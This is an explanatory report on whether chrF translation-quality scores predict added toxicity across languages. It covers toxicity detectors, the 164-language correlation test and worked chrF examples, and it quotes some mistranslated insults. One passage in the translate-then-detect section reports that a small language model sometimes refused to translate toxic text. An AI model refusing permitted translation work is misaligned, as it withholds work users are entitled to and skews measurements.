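# Testing whether translation quality predicts added toxicity: chrF correlations across languages

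## Added toxicity and the question of whether quality predicts it

Most machine translation errors are harmless, such as a clumsy phrase or a wrong tense, but systems occasionally insert an insult, a slur or an obscenity into the translation of a civil sentence. Researchers use the term "added toxicity" for toxic content that appears in a translation but not in the source text.

A test over 164 languages, first posted in 2022, found almost no relation between translation quality and added toxicity. A strong relation would have let developers presume little added toxicity wherever the translations are good. Testing for it language by language is slow, and a large system may serve two hundred languages, nearly all of which already have general quality scores.

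### What the term covers

"Toxicity" here means profanity, or language that may incite hate, violence or abuse against a person or group. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from earlier translation work at Meta, which has produced most of the research on the subject.

*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model translated the English sentence "Hi! I'm a gangly child" into a Catalan sentence describing the child as "malparit", roughly a bastard. Nothing in the English is rude, so the insult counts as added toxicity. The paper classes it as a mistranslation because it appears exactly where a translation of "gangly" should be. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination, another form of added toxicity, in which the toxic word corresponds to nothing in the source.

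Deleted toxicity, where the source contains an insult that the translation lacks, does not count as added toxicity. *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (Al Sharou and Specia, 2022) describes an abusive English comment that ended in a vulgar hashtag. Google Translate dropped the vulgar word from its Arabic version, while Bing and Systran left it in English. Deletion can do harm because it hides abuse from its target. But Alastruey and colleagues write that in their experience users mind added toxicity more, and they too measure only added toxicity.

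A faithful translation of a toxic source, such as a threat translated as a threat, does not count as added toxicity. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Meta's 200-language system, states that a general-purpose translator should render any content adequately, including toxic language, and should add no toxicity of its own. Measuring added toxicity therefore requires comparing the output with the source, as well as counting the toxic words in the output.

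Added toxicity is harder to define when the source and the translation differ only in how offensive they are. The English word "queer", for example, is often translated into Spanish or Catalan as a slur that is related in meaning but far more offensive. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues treat such cases as toxic translations. Alastruey and colleagues count toxicity as added when the output contains more toxic items than the source, so a sentence with one insult gains toxicity if its translation has two.

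### Its place among critical errors

Added toxicity is one kind of critical error, which Al Sharou and Specia define as a translation whose meaning deviates so drastically from the source that it misleads, with possible consequences for health, safety, legal position, reputation, religion or money. Five of the seven categories in their taxonomy come from a 2021 shared task on detecting such errors, and they added one for instructions and one for other deviations. The examples below are theirs, with the translations put back into English.

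| Category | Published example |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | A crude complaint that someone is killing the planet becomes a wish that the planet may kill the reader (Arabic) |
| Health and safety | "Gerd", a reflux disease, becomes "root disease" (Chinese) |
| Named entities | The name "Rocky" becomes "rock" (Italian) |
| Sentiment or negation | A question about restaurants that do not serve pork loses its "not" (Arabic) |
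| Numbers, times, units, dates | "Two and a half times" becomes "double" (Arabic) |
| Instructions | "Can anyone help?" becomes "Can I help you?" (Arabic) |
| Other | "Beware of him" becomes "is aware of him" (Italian) |

The toxicity category covers toxic content that the system introduces, deletes, turns into different words, or leaves in the source language. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues narrow this category to added toxicity, meaning new toxicity that the system introduces.

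Sorting real errors into these categories is harder than the table makes it look. Al Sharou and Specia had three translators per language mark 100 machine-translated sentences in Chinese, Italian and Arabic. The translators agreed well on whether a sentence contained any critical error, with average kappa ranging from 0.71 for Arabic to 0.83 for Chinese (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed less on the type of error, with kappa between 0.42 and 0.62. Toxicity was the most common type in all three languages, but the researchers had deliberately picked sentences with offensive language, so those counts don't show how common it is in ordinary text.

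In the best-known case of added toxicity, a Palestinian worker posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook in 2017, the automatic translation into Hebrew read "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The translation introduced a threat that was not in the Arabic. It contained no swear word, so a program that looks for entries on a list of bad words would probably have missed it.

### Why quality might predict it

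The usual quality scores do not reflect how serious an error is. chrF, one of the most common, measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much the short character sequences in a machine translation overlap with those in a human translation of the same text. Mistranslating "gangly" as an insult lowers the score about as much as mistranslating it as a harmless adjective of the same length.

chrF is practical because it needs no human reader once a human reference translation exists, and many languages have such translations. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) reports scores for many languages on chrF++, a variant that also counts words, including 67.2 for French and 20.6 for Fon, a language of West Africa. Alastruey and colleagues computed chrF++ for translations of the Bible from English into 1,560 languages.

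A toxicity test needs a list of toxic words or a trained classifier for every target language (the language into which the system translates). It also needs many sentences, because added toxicity is rare, and native speakers to check the results. If high chrF scores reliably went with low added toxicity, a developer could estimate the risk from those scores and run the expensive toxicity tests only on the lowest-scoring languages.

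Whether translation quality predicts added toxicity is a question about correlation. Pearson's r, a common correlation coefficient, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from -1 (one falls as the other rises, exactly along a line) through 0 (no straight-line trend) to +1 (both rise together, exactly along a line). Each target language supplies one data point, made up of its chrF score and its added-toxicity rate, which is the share of translations into that language in which a detector or a human reader finds added toxicity. For chrF to stand in for a toxicity test, r would have to be strongly negative.

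There is a reasonable argument that translation quality should predict added toxicity. Bad translations contain wrong words, and some wrong words are insults, so the languages with the worst translations should have the most added insults. A shortage of data is the likely cause of both. A language's resource level is the amount of translated text available for training a system on it. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues class a language as low-resource if it has fewer than one million public sentence pairs with any other language in their set, after removing duplicates. By this definition, 150 of their 204 languages are low-resource. They count pairs with any language, not just English, because most of the translated text in a language of Francophone Africa may be paired with French.

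Translation quality does rise with resource level. Alastruey and colleagues divide resource levels more finely. With their bands, the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's model averages a chrF++ of 57.2 when translating from English into languages with more than 50 million sentence pairs, 44.3 for those with 1 to 50 million, and 32.5 for those with 1,000 to 40,000.

Hallucination also varies with translation quality. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) examined M2M-100, an older family of models for 100 languages. In low-resource pairs with English, all three sizes of the model hallucinated in more than 10% of translations on average; in high-resource pairs, the average never exceeded 0.03%. Among the low-resource languages, better quality scores correlated strongly with fewer hallucinations. The researchers found toxic hallucinations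 almost exclusively in low-resource pairs, and mostly in translations out of English. In Tamil, more than one hallucination in eight contained toxic text. These results are what one would expect if toxic words were simply a by-product of bad translation.

The same study also supports the opposite expectation, that toxic errors have causes of their own. Several models produced the same toxic phrases when translating unrelated source sentences, which would not be expected if the errors were random. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches for these phrases among the web texts from which the training data came. Larger models did not necessarily produce fewer of them. A bad sentence pair in the training data can thus cause a particular insult to appear in translations into one language, however good translation into that language generally is.

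*ReSeTOX* (2023) also suggests that added toxicity can fall substantially with little change in translation quality. Its method adjusts a translation model's attention weights, which govern how much each word influences the next. Across languages, this cut added toxicity by 57% on average, while quality scores on ordinary text barely changed. The result does not establish how the two vary from one language to another, where a shortage of data might still raise toxicity and lower quality.

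If one translation in 300 contains an insult, the insults are too rare to noticeably lower a chrF score, which averages over every word of every sentence. Any correlation between chrF and added toxicity across languages must therefore come from a shared cause that makes a system both mistranslate ordinary words and produce toxic ones.

### The test over 164 languages

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues put the matter to a test, though almost in passing: the correlation takes up two sentences of a paper mainly concerned with where toxic errors come from. The paper appeared in the *Findings* of the EMNLP conference in December 2023. (Its first author, Marta Costa-jussà, is also the first author of *No Language Left Behind*.)

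The researchers tested the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, the model family from that earlier project. They needed source sentences that would provoke toxic errors, which formal prose seldom does, so they used HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences about people. A program generates these by inserting nearly 600 descriptions, such as "disabled" or "hard of hearing", into templates to form sentences like "I am a disabled parent." The descriptions cover 13 demographic themes, including ability, race and sexual orientation. The model translated every sentence into 164 languages, producing about 77.6 million translations. The researchers left out 36 other languages, mostly because the detector could not split their text into words.

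The detector used a word list for each language and marked a translation as toxic if it contained at least one entry. None of the English sentences triggered it, so every hit in a translation counted as added toxicity. This neatly avoids having to compare each translation with its source, but it works only at the level of words. Some of the English templates express hatred of the group they name ("I hate…"), and a reader could fairly call those sentences toxic before they are translated.

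The researchers could not compute chrF on HolisticBias because it exists only in English, with no human translations to compare against. They instead measured translation quality on FLORES-200, a set of 3,001 sentences from Wikimedia projects that professionals had translated into about 200 languages. Each language's chrF score and added toxicity measurement therefore come from the same model translating quite different text.

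Pearson's r between chrF and added toxicity across languages was -0.06. The 95% bootstrap interval, a range of plausible values found by recomputing the coefficient on many resamples of the data, ran from -0.23 to +0.12. The negative sign is what we would expect if better translation came with less added toxicity, but the correlation is negligible and the interval includes zero. Even a correlation of -0.23 would explain only about 5% of the variation in toxicity between languages in a linear fit, which is too little to help decide which languages to test.

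Rates of added toxicity were low but varied widely, from 0% to 5%. The upper limit is partly artificial because the researchers had removed languages above it, judging their word lists defective. The average was 0.36%, or about 1,700 of the 472,991 sentences. All but 13 languages stayed below 1%. Six languages (Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin) exceeded 2%, or more than 9,400 flagged sentences each.

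Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues remark that the languages with the most added toxicity tend to be low-resource, and four of these six are (all but Indonesian and Tswana). But roughly three quarters of the languages in the NLLB set are low-resource, so a random six would typically include four or five. The top of the ranking is therefore weak evidence for a link with resource level. Indonesian, which has ample training data, also fits poorly with the expectation that added toxicity disappears as translation improves.

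The researchers leave open why the rates differ so much, but write that part of the variation may come from the quality of the model and part from word lists that are more sensitive in some languages than in others. If one language's list catches twice as much toxicity as another's, their toxicity rates will differ for reasons unrelated to translation. Haphazard differences of this sort push the measured correlation towards zero even where a real one exists.

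## Measuring the added-toxicity rate in each language

A language's added-toxicity rate depends on the translation system, the sentences it translates, and the detector used to search the output for toxicity. The choice of sentences or detector can make the rates for two languages differ even when the system translates equally well into both.

### Test sentences that provoke errors

HolisticBias combines each descriptor, such as "disabled", with 30 nouns, which can be gendered ("girl") or neutral ("kid"). The descriptor can come before the noun, after it ("a parent who is hard of hearing") or in place of it ("I am disabled"), and the templates allow singular and plural forms. Each descriptor appears in about 780 sentences on average.

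This repetition has some value, because a model may translate the same word differently in different sentences. But it also makes errors cluster around particular words. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues counted 374 toxic mistranslations of "queer" in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French, 201 in Basque and only 24 in Catalan. The word accounts for nearly a quarter of the 897 confirmed toxic translations in French. If the descriptor list had left it out, the French rate would have been 0.14% instead of 0.19%.

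Clumping may matter even more for the languages at the top of the ranking. In Yoruba and Luo, which both have rates above 2%, most of the toxic words correspond to a word in the template, and that word is almost always "worst", as in "I think disabled parents are the worst." One bad translation of "worst" or one overly broad word-list entry could therefore produce much of the rate in either language.

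In HolisticBias, the theme with the most added toxicity is nonsense words such as "blicket" and "coodle", at 3.0% of translations. Sexual orientation follows at 1.5%, gender and sex at 0.7%, and ability at 0.4%. Within the nonsense group, "doff" led to toxic translations especially often. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues suspect that the model read it as "dof", South African slang for stupid. Few people will ever need to translate words like "blicket", so a HolisticBias rate does not estimate how often ordinary users will see toxic translations. It is useful for comparing languages because every language gets the same difficult sentences.

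Ordinary formal text produces far fewer toxic errors than HolisticBias. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues first looked for added toxicity in translations of the FLORES-200 test portion, 1,012 sentences in which they found only three toxic items. Their word lists flagged 0.80% of the translations out of English, but most of those hits were probably false. When native speakers later checked FLORES-200 translations in eight languages, they confirmed only 5 of 37 hits: 4 in Kinyarwanda, 1 in Simplified Chinese, and none in Catalan, Traditional Chinese, French, Spanish, Persian or Basque. On HolisticBias, the same model produced 4,951 confirmed cases in Kinyarwanda alone.

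Much of the gap between 4 and 4,951 comes from the size of the two sets, since HolisticBias has 467 times as many sentences. Per sentence, the Kinyarwanda rates are 0.40% and 1.05%. Size does not explain the whole gap, because at the HolisticBias rates, 1,012 sentences in each of the eight languages should have yielded about 29 confirmed cases in total, not 5. Basque alone should have yielded 10 and had none.

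Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues suggest that encyclopedic prose leads to little added toxicity because it contains few of the likely triggers, which include words missing from the model's vocabulary, rare words, and odd combinations such as "potbellied veterans". Speech translation shows the same contrast. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which introduced a Meta model for translating speech and text, reports added toxicity in 32 target languages when the model translated from English on FLEURS, a spoken counterpart of FLORES, and in 84 on HolisticBias.

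A set of 1,012 sentences is also too small to rank languages whose rates are this low, because the ranking would mostly reflect chance. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues grouped 144 languages by HolisticBias rate, with 57 below 0.1% and another 68 between 0.1% and 0.5%. If a language's true rate is 0.1%, a test of 1,012 sentences will contain one toxic translation on average, and none more than a third of the time.

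### Matching words against a list

ETOX, the detector in the 164-language test, needs a list of toxic words and phrases for each language. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues had professionals translate an English list, with notes on each entry's meaning, part of speech and register. The translators could add inflected forms and up to about forty insults with no English equivalent. The lists cover profanity, common insults, pornographic terms, frequent hate speech, bullying expressions, and body parts associated with sex.

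The detector converts the sentence and the list to lower case. It then searches the sentence for each entry, usually one to three words long, and counts a match only if the entry has a space, a punctuation mark or an end of the sentence on each side. "Bass" therefore does not match "ass". One match, such as "malparit" in the Catalan sentence about the gangly child, is enough to mark the sentence as toxic.

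This method covers 200 languages, and anyone can see exactly which word caused a hit. However, some entries are toxic only in certain contexts, as *ReSeTOX* notes, and the detector ignores context. It also cannot find toxicity that doesn't come from a particular word, such as a veiled threat.

Differences between the word lists are a greater worry for a comparison across languages. The shortest list has 36 entries, the longest has 6,078, and the median is 143. Length alone doesn't show which lists are better. The Czech list has 2,534 entries largely because Czech words take many endings, and a detector that matches only complete words needs every form.

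Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues tested the lists on English internet comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. No such labels existed for 200 languages, so they used NLLB-200 to translate the comments. The detector found 71% of the toxic comments in English and 64% in French. Across all target languages with reasonably good translation (a chrF++ score above 45), it found an average of 23%. At these detection rates, French would appear to have almost three times as much toxicity as an average language with the same true rate.

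Part of that drop may come from the translations. If the model turned an insult into something milder, the detector correctly found nothing, but the test still counts a miss. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues acknowledge that translation quality may confound the result. They also found that the detector was markedly worse in low-resource languages, even after they restricted the sample to those with better translation.

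If the detector catches a larger share of toxic sentences in languages with good translation, measured toxicity will be too high in those languages relative to the others, which pushes the correlation upwards. A true negative correlation, with less toxicity where translation is better, could shrink to zero. This may have happened in the 164-language test, but nobody has measured the lists' sensitivity across those languages well enough to tell.

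The same test gives another reason to prefer HolisticBias to free text. On average, the detector flagged 2.6% of the harmless comments, about seven times the average added-toxicity rate on HolisticBias. The comments were longer than HolisticBias sentences and had more varied vocabulary, which created more chances for a false match. On text like that, false alarms would make added toxicity hard to measure.

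### Checking the results by hand

An added-toxicity rate based on a word list can be wrong because the list flags some harmless translations and misses some toxic ones. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues had native speakers check for both errors in eight languages. The speakers judged whether the matching word in each flagged sentence was toxic in context, and they read a sample of up to 300 unflagged sentences per language.

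| Language | Flagged | False | Rate before check | Rate after check | Toxic in unflagged sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 1.11% | 1.05% | 0 of 255 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 1.02% | 1.01% | 7 of 279 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0 of 271 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 0.25% | 0.16% | 0 of 273 |
| French | 898 | 1 | 0.19% | 0.19% | 8 of 276 |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0 of 279 |
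| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 29 | 0.010% | 0.004% | 0 of 280 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 2 of 280 |

In most of these languages, false hits make little difference to the rate. Persian is the main exception. It has 1,192 hits in 472,991 translations, a rate of 0.25%. Removing the 427 false hits leaves 765 and lowers the rate to 0.16%, which moves Persian from above French to below it. In Simplified Chinese, 59.2% of the hits are false, but there are only 49 hits in total, so the rate is tiny with or without them.

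Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues call the 59.2%, and the corresponding 35.8% for Persian, false-positive rates. The label is a bit misleading, because these figures are the share of hits that are wrong, whereas a false-positive rate is normally the share of clean sentences that a detector wrongly flags. By the normal definition, the Persian false-positive rate is 427 out of roughly 472,000 clean sentences, or 0.09%. The 35.8% is still the right number for correcting the Persian added-toxicity rate.

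None of the six languages with rates above 2% was among the eight checked. The check therefore gives little assurance about these six, which include Yoruba and Luo, whose high rates depend on the word "worst".

Missed toxicity is the harder problem. In French, 8 of the 276 unflagged sentences sampled were toxic, or 2.9%. That share almost certainly does not hold for all 472,093 unflagged French translations, because the researchers drew the sample from the themes, templates and nouns most likely to produce toxic words. If it did hold, there would be nearly 13,700 missed cases, fifteen times the number of hits.

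The trouble is that a far smaller miss rate would still matter. If the detector missed toxicity in only 0.19% of the unflagged French translations, about one in 525, there would be 898 missed cases, as many as the detector flagged. The true French rate would then be about 0.38%, twice the measured one. In general:

corrected rate = (confirmed hits + unflagged sentences × miss rate) ÷ all sentences

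The samples are too small to estimate the miss rate. Even if 276 randomly chosen sentences contained no toxicity, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Ruling out a rate above 0.2% would take about 1,500 random sentences per language without a miss. Sampling risky sentences is an efficient way to find gaps in a list, which was the purpose here, but correcting the rate also requires a random sample.

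The native speakers were also told to report a missed word only if it was another form of an existing entry, such as a plural absent from the list. They were to leave out insults that the list lacked altogether, even ones they personally found toxic. The researchers reasonably thought that judging such cases would go beyond the scope of their analysis. But the instruction means that zero misses in Spanish or Kinyarwanda shows only that the lists had most of the word forms they needed. In Traditional Chinese, a clean result was misleading. The detector flagged nothing in 472,991 translations, yet a sample of 280 contained two toxic ones.

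### Classifiers built on sentence embeddings

A trained classifier can find some of the toxicity that word lists miss. The best-known classifiers work in only a few languages, because training normally requires many labelled examples in each. A classifier can avoid this requirement by using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each sentence's meaning. A multilingual encoder produces similar embeddings for sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. A classifier trained on embeddings of English and Spanish examples can therefore, in principle, detect toxicity in every language the encoder covers.

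Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *MuTox*, built a classifier of this type on SONAR, an encoder for 200 written languages. They had people label 20,000 spoken utterances each in English and Spanish, and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Profanity, hate speech, pornographic language and threats or bullying counted as toxic. Mild slang and hostility towards things, such as hating a film, did not. Annotators could also mark an utterance as toxic for its effect on the listener, which no word list can capture.

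On transcripts of speech, MuTox reached an average F1 score of 0.38, against 0.19 for ETOX. (F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are toxic with the share of toxic sentences that the detector flags; a perfect detector scores 1.) ETOX found over 80% of profanity but did poorly on hate speech and threats of violence. This weakness may matter less for added toxicity in translation, since a mistranslated word is more likely to produce an obscenity than a coherent threat. But mistranslations do sometimes produce threats, as in the "attack them" case from Facebook.

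Across utterances, the correlation between ETOX and MuTox was only 0.12 when both were run on transcripts, and 0.06 when MuTox was run directly on the audio. The two detectors could still rank languages similarly, since errors on single sentences can average out. But a correlation between chrF and added toxicity computed with ETOX may not hold with a different detector.

In 2026, Alastruey and colleagues introduced OmniTOX, the successor to MuTox. It replaces MuTox's SONAR encoder with OmniSONAR, which covers more than 1,600 languages, and adds a small neural network of about 590,000 parameters on top. Averaged over 30 languages, OmniTOX reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for MuTox. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic sentence higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

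AUC varies widely around the average, from 0.664 in the worst language to 0.972 in the best. In the worst language, the classifier ranks a toxic sentence below a clean one about a third of the time. Part of the spread may be sampling noise, because 28 of the languages had test sets of only 137 to 245 sentences. There is no test for the other 1,570 or so languages. A version trained only on English and Spanish still averaged 0.82 over the 30 languages, which is some reason to expect the classifier to work in languages without labelled data, but the 30 are mostly well-resourced ones like French and Polish.

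Embedding classifiers may also fail in the same languages as translation systems. According to *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), the encoder learns only from pairs of translated sentences. Where such pairs are scarce, both the embeddings and the translations are likely to be worse. Alastruey and colleagues warn that the embeddings may be weaker for languages with little data. One of the translation models they tested for toxicity, OMT-NLLB, is built on the same encoder as OmniTOX, so the classifier is not independent of the model it evaluates. In one of their quality comparisons, they chose an outside metric over their own partly to avoid this kind of overlap.

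### Translating into English before classifying

English has the best toxicity classifiers, so another option is to translate the output back into English and classify the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez et al., 2025) compared this approach with classifying the original text directly, in 17 languages, for general toxicity detection such as moderating social media posts. When no classifier had been trained on closely matching data, translating first gave the higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages. The advantage grew with the quality of the translation into English and with the amount of web text in the language.

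That helps moderators, who want the best detector available for each language, but it is a serious problem for a correlation between translation quality and toxicity. Quality would be both the variable under study and part of the instrument that measures toxicity.

The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Let t be the true share of toxic translations in a language. Let s be the share of those whose toxicity survives translation back into English, and a the share of clean sentences that acquire an insult on the way. With a perfect English classifier, the measured rate is then

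measured rate = t × s + (1 − t) × a

Suppose the true rate is 0.3% in two languages. The first has good translation into English (s = 90%, a = 0.05%), so its measured rate is 0.32%. The second has poor translation (s = 40%, a = 0.5%), so its measured rate is 0.62%, almost twice as high despite the same true rate. Across many such languages, the method alone would produce a negative correlation between quality and measured toxicity.

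The distortion can also go the other way and make the correlation positive. If poor translation mostly loses insults and rarely invents them, say with a = 0.05% in both languages, the measured rate in the second language is 0.17%, and it appears to have less added toxicity than the first. Without knowing s and a for each language, nobody could tell which effect was larger.

Translation systems sometimes invent insults. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues show a Wolof sentence about biological clocks that was translated into English as a remark about "self-absorbed idiots". Refusals are a newer cause of lost insults. Bell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model, sometimes refused to translate toxic text. If the program then treats a refusal as a harmless sentence, toxic cases in particular disappear. After extra training on translation, the sample that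 people checked by hand contained no refusals.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) similarly describes translating first as a design choice that introduces its own errors. For the question here, it is safer to search for toxicity in the target language itself, even with a cruder detector. The ETOX rates in the 164-language test at least avoid the circularity of using one translation to judge another.

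Asking a large language model to judge the text directly would also avoid it. Bell and colleagues got poor results from such a judge in low-resource languages, where translating the text and then using a conventional classifier did better in six of seven cases. But their judge was again Llama 3.1 8B, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. It would take a separate test to find out how evenly those models detect toxicity across 164 languages.

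### Comparing the scores of source and translation

Every ETOX hit in a HolisticBias translation counts as added toxicity because no English sentence in the dataset matches ETOX's list. But a classifier that responds to meaning may well give "I hate disabled parents" a high score in English, and a faithful translation should then get a high score too, so a high translation score alone doesn't show added toxicity. Alastruey and colleagues therefore compare the two scores in a four-step procedure.

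OmniTOX produces a logit for each sentence, the logarithm of the odds that the sentence is toxic. Some languages get higher logits than others even on harmless text, so the first step is to correct for this bias. Alastruey and colleagues estimate each language's bias as its average logit on BOUQuET, a set of professionally written, non-toxic sentences with translations into many languages. They then subtract that average from every score in the language.

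Next, they subtract the source's corrected score from the translation's. The result, Δ, is positive if the translation looks more toxic than the source.

The third step sets a threshold for Δ in each translation direction, such as English to Catalan. The threshold is the 95th percentile of Δ on BOUQuET, so about 5% of harmless pairs exceed it. Directions that BOUQuET does not cover share one global threshold.

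Finally, a translation counts as toxic only if its Δ exceeds the threshold and the classifier gives it a probability of toxicity above 0.20. The second condition excludes small changes in probability near zero, which logits exaggerate. A rise from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the logit, as much as a rise from 20% to about 72%, though only the second rise is a concern.

This procedure removes two differences between languages. Subtracting the average takes out a constant bias, and a separate threshold for each direction allows for scores that fluctuate more in some languages than in others. (Where a direction has its own threshold, that threshold already absorbs any constant bias. The first step then has no effect on which sentences exceed it, though it still affects the average Δ.)

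The last condition brings back some of the bias because, as Alastruey and colleagues write the formula, the probability depends on the uncorrected logit. If two languages have average logits of −5 and −2.5, a translation that scores 2 points above its language's average has a probability of about 5% in the first and 38% in the second. Only the second translation can count as toxic, although both differ equally from harmless text in their own language.

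More importantly, a threshold that gives every language the same false-alarm rate does not give them the same detection rate. If toxic and clean sentences both have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, a classifier at the top of the AUC range (0.972) catches about 85% of toxic sentences at a 5% false-alarm rate, while one at the bottom (0.664) catches about 15%. Two languages with the same amount of added toxicity could therefore differ almost sixfold in the number of cases found.

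Alastruey and colleagues applied the method to four translation systems and 207 languages, using BOUQuET as the test text. Flagging rates for translation into English ranged from 0.25% for Google's Gemma 3 to 1.10% for NLLB-200. For translation out of English, the direction that matters for comparing target languages, they were between 0.04% and 0.07%. The researchers conclude that none of the systems adds toxicity to a meaningful extent.

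They also warn that BOUQuET, like FLORES, may be poor at triggering added toxicity, and suggest using more suitable sentences in future. This warning matters at least as much as the result. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues had turned to HolisticBias because translations of formal sentences showed too little added toxicity to support conclusions. At a rate of 0.06%, a tester would see about one flagged translation in 1,700, far too few to rank 207 languages.

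The results also conflict with the earlier ones on which direction of translation adds more toxicity. With word lists and FLORES-200, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues found about three times as much potential toxicity in translations out of English as in translations into it (0.80% against 0.27%). With OmniTOX and BOUQuET, the smaller NLLB-200 model shows the reverse, with 0.07% out of English and 1.10% into it. The model size and the test sentences differ, but the detectors are also a likely cause. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues suspected that some of their lists flagged too much, and OmniTOX had more training examples in English than in any other language, so it may be more sensitive in English. If a change of method can reverse the comparison between the two directions, native speakers need to check differences of a few tenths of a percent between individual languages before those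 differences can be relied on.

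## Measuring translation quality with chrF

Maja Popović introduced chrF in 2015 to measure the overlap in character sequences between a machine translation and a human reference. The same score can mean different things in different target languages, which complicates using chrF across 164 languages.

### How chrF works

A character n-gram is a string of n consecutive characters. The French word "gars" (guy), for example, contains the 2-grams "ga", "ar" and "rs". chrF removes the spaces from the translation and the reference, then counts the n-grams of every length from 1 to 6. For each length n it computes:

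- precision Pₙ = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the translation
- recall Rₙ = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

If an n-gram occurs twice in the translation but only once in the reference, it counts as one match. chrF averages the six precisions to get P and the six recalls to get R, and combines them into one score:

chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

The parameter β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. The usual value is 2, which gives recall more weight and turns the formula into 500 × P × R ÷ (4P + R). A translation's score therefore tends to drop more for omitting text than for adding it. This weighting is unhelpful for detecting added toxicity, since an inserted insult mainly lowers precision.

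chrF++, which Popović proposed in 2017, also counts single words and pairs of adjacent words. It averages precision and recall over eight kinds of n-gram, six of characters and two of words, and otherwise works in the same way.

### A worked example

*ReSeTOX* gives an example in which the smallest NLLB-200 model translated "I have a friend who is a stinky guy" into French. The reference translation is "J'ai un ami qui est un gars puant", but the model wrote "putain" (literally "whore", and a common swear word) instead of "puant" ("stinky"). A harmless alternative would be "J'ai un ami qui sent mauvais" ("I have a friend who smells bad"). The table compares the model's translation and this alternative with the reference.

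| n | N-grams in reference | Toxic output: matches / total | Harmless paraphrase: matches / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 / 28 | 21 / 24 |
| 2 | 26 | 22 / 27 | 12 / 23 |
| 3 | 25 | 21 / 26 | 10 / 22 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 / 25 | 9 / 21 |
| 5 | 23 | 19 / 24 | 8 / 20 |
| 6 | 22 | 18 / 23 | 7 / 19 |

For the toxic output, the 2-gram precision is 22/27 and the 2-gram recall is 22/26. Averaging over all six n-gram lengths gives P = 0.827 and R = 0.861, so the score is 500 × 0.827 × 0.861 ÷ (4 × 0.827 + 0.861) = 85.4. The paraphrase is polite and accurate, but it has P = 0.508 and R = 0.447, which gives 45.8, just over half the toxic output's score.

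Switching to chrF++ hardly helps. If the full stop counts as a word, the scores become 84.5 and 46.6.

The paraphrase scores low because it uses different words, which any comparison with a single reference would punish to some extent. It is more telling to compare translations that keep the rest of the sentence intact:

| Ending after "J'ai un ami qui est un" | What happened | chrF |
|---|---|---|
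| "gars putain." | An obscenity replaces "stinky" | 85.4 |
| "putain de gars puant." | The translation is right but adds an obscenity | 83.8 |
| "gars." | "Stinky" is missing | 79.3 |
| "gars gentil." | "Kind" replaces "stinky" | 77.3 |

Both obscene versions score higher than both harmless mistakes. "Putain" scores well because it happens to contain every letter of "puant", and the inserted "putain de" because it leaves nearly all of the reference in place. The order could easily change with other words, because chrF compares characters and does not measure harm.

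The usual software scores a whole test set by adding up the n-gram counts of all sentences before it computes the precisions and recalls. "Putain" lowers its own sentence's score by 14.6 points, but one such mistake in every 300 sentences would lower the language's score by only about 0.05.

An obscenity that replaces the whole sentence can get a low chrF score. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages*, report that a language model translated an Udmurt exclamation meaning "Dear mother!" as "Damn it!". With "Dear mother!" as the reference, "Damn it!" has a chrF of 8.2, but the harmless and equally wrong "Good luck!" would score lower, at 3.1.

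### High scores for dangerous translations

Other metrics also give fairly high scores to some dangerous errors. Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024), in *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, used Google Translate to put Arabic tweets about depression and suicidal thoughts into English. They ran a classifier to find translations that no longer looked like posts about mental health. Manual checks then identified about 2,200 mistranslations, about 800 of them critical. One tweet meaning "I really want to commit suicide" became "I really don't want to commit suicide".

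On the critical errors, BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings, averaged 0.91 out of 1. METEOR, which accepts synonyms and matching word stems as well as exact matches, averaged 0.56. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, averaged 0.30.

These averages are weaker evidence than they seem. Raw BERTScore values tend to bunch near the top of the scale, and a rescaled version gave 0.51 instead of 0.91. Saadany and colleagues also report no scores for correct translations or harmless mistakes, so the averages don't show how much a critical error lowers a score. Their references were corrections of the faulty translations, so the two probably overlapped more than they would have with independent references.

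They did not test chrF, but it is easy to calculate for the tweet above. The translation that reverses the tweet's meaning scores 85.2 because the wrong "don't" leaves almost every n-gram of the correct sentence intact.

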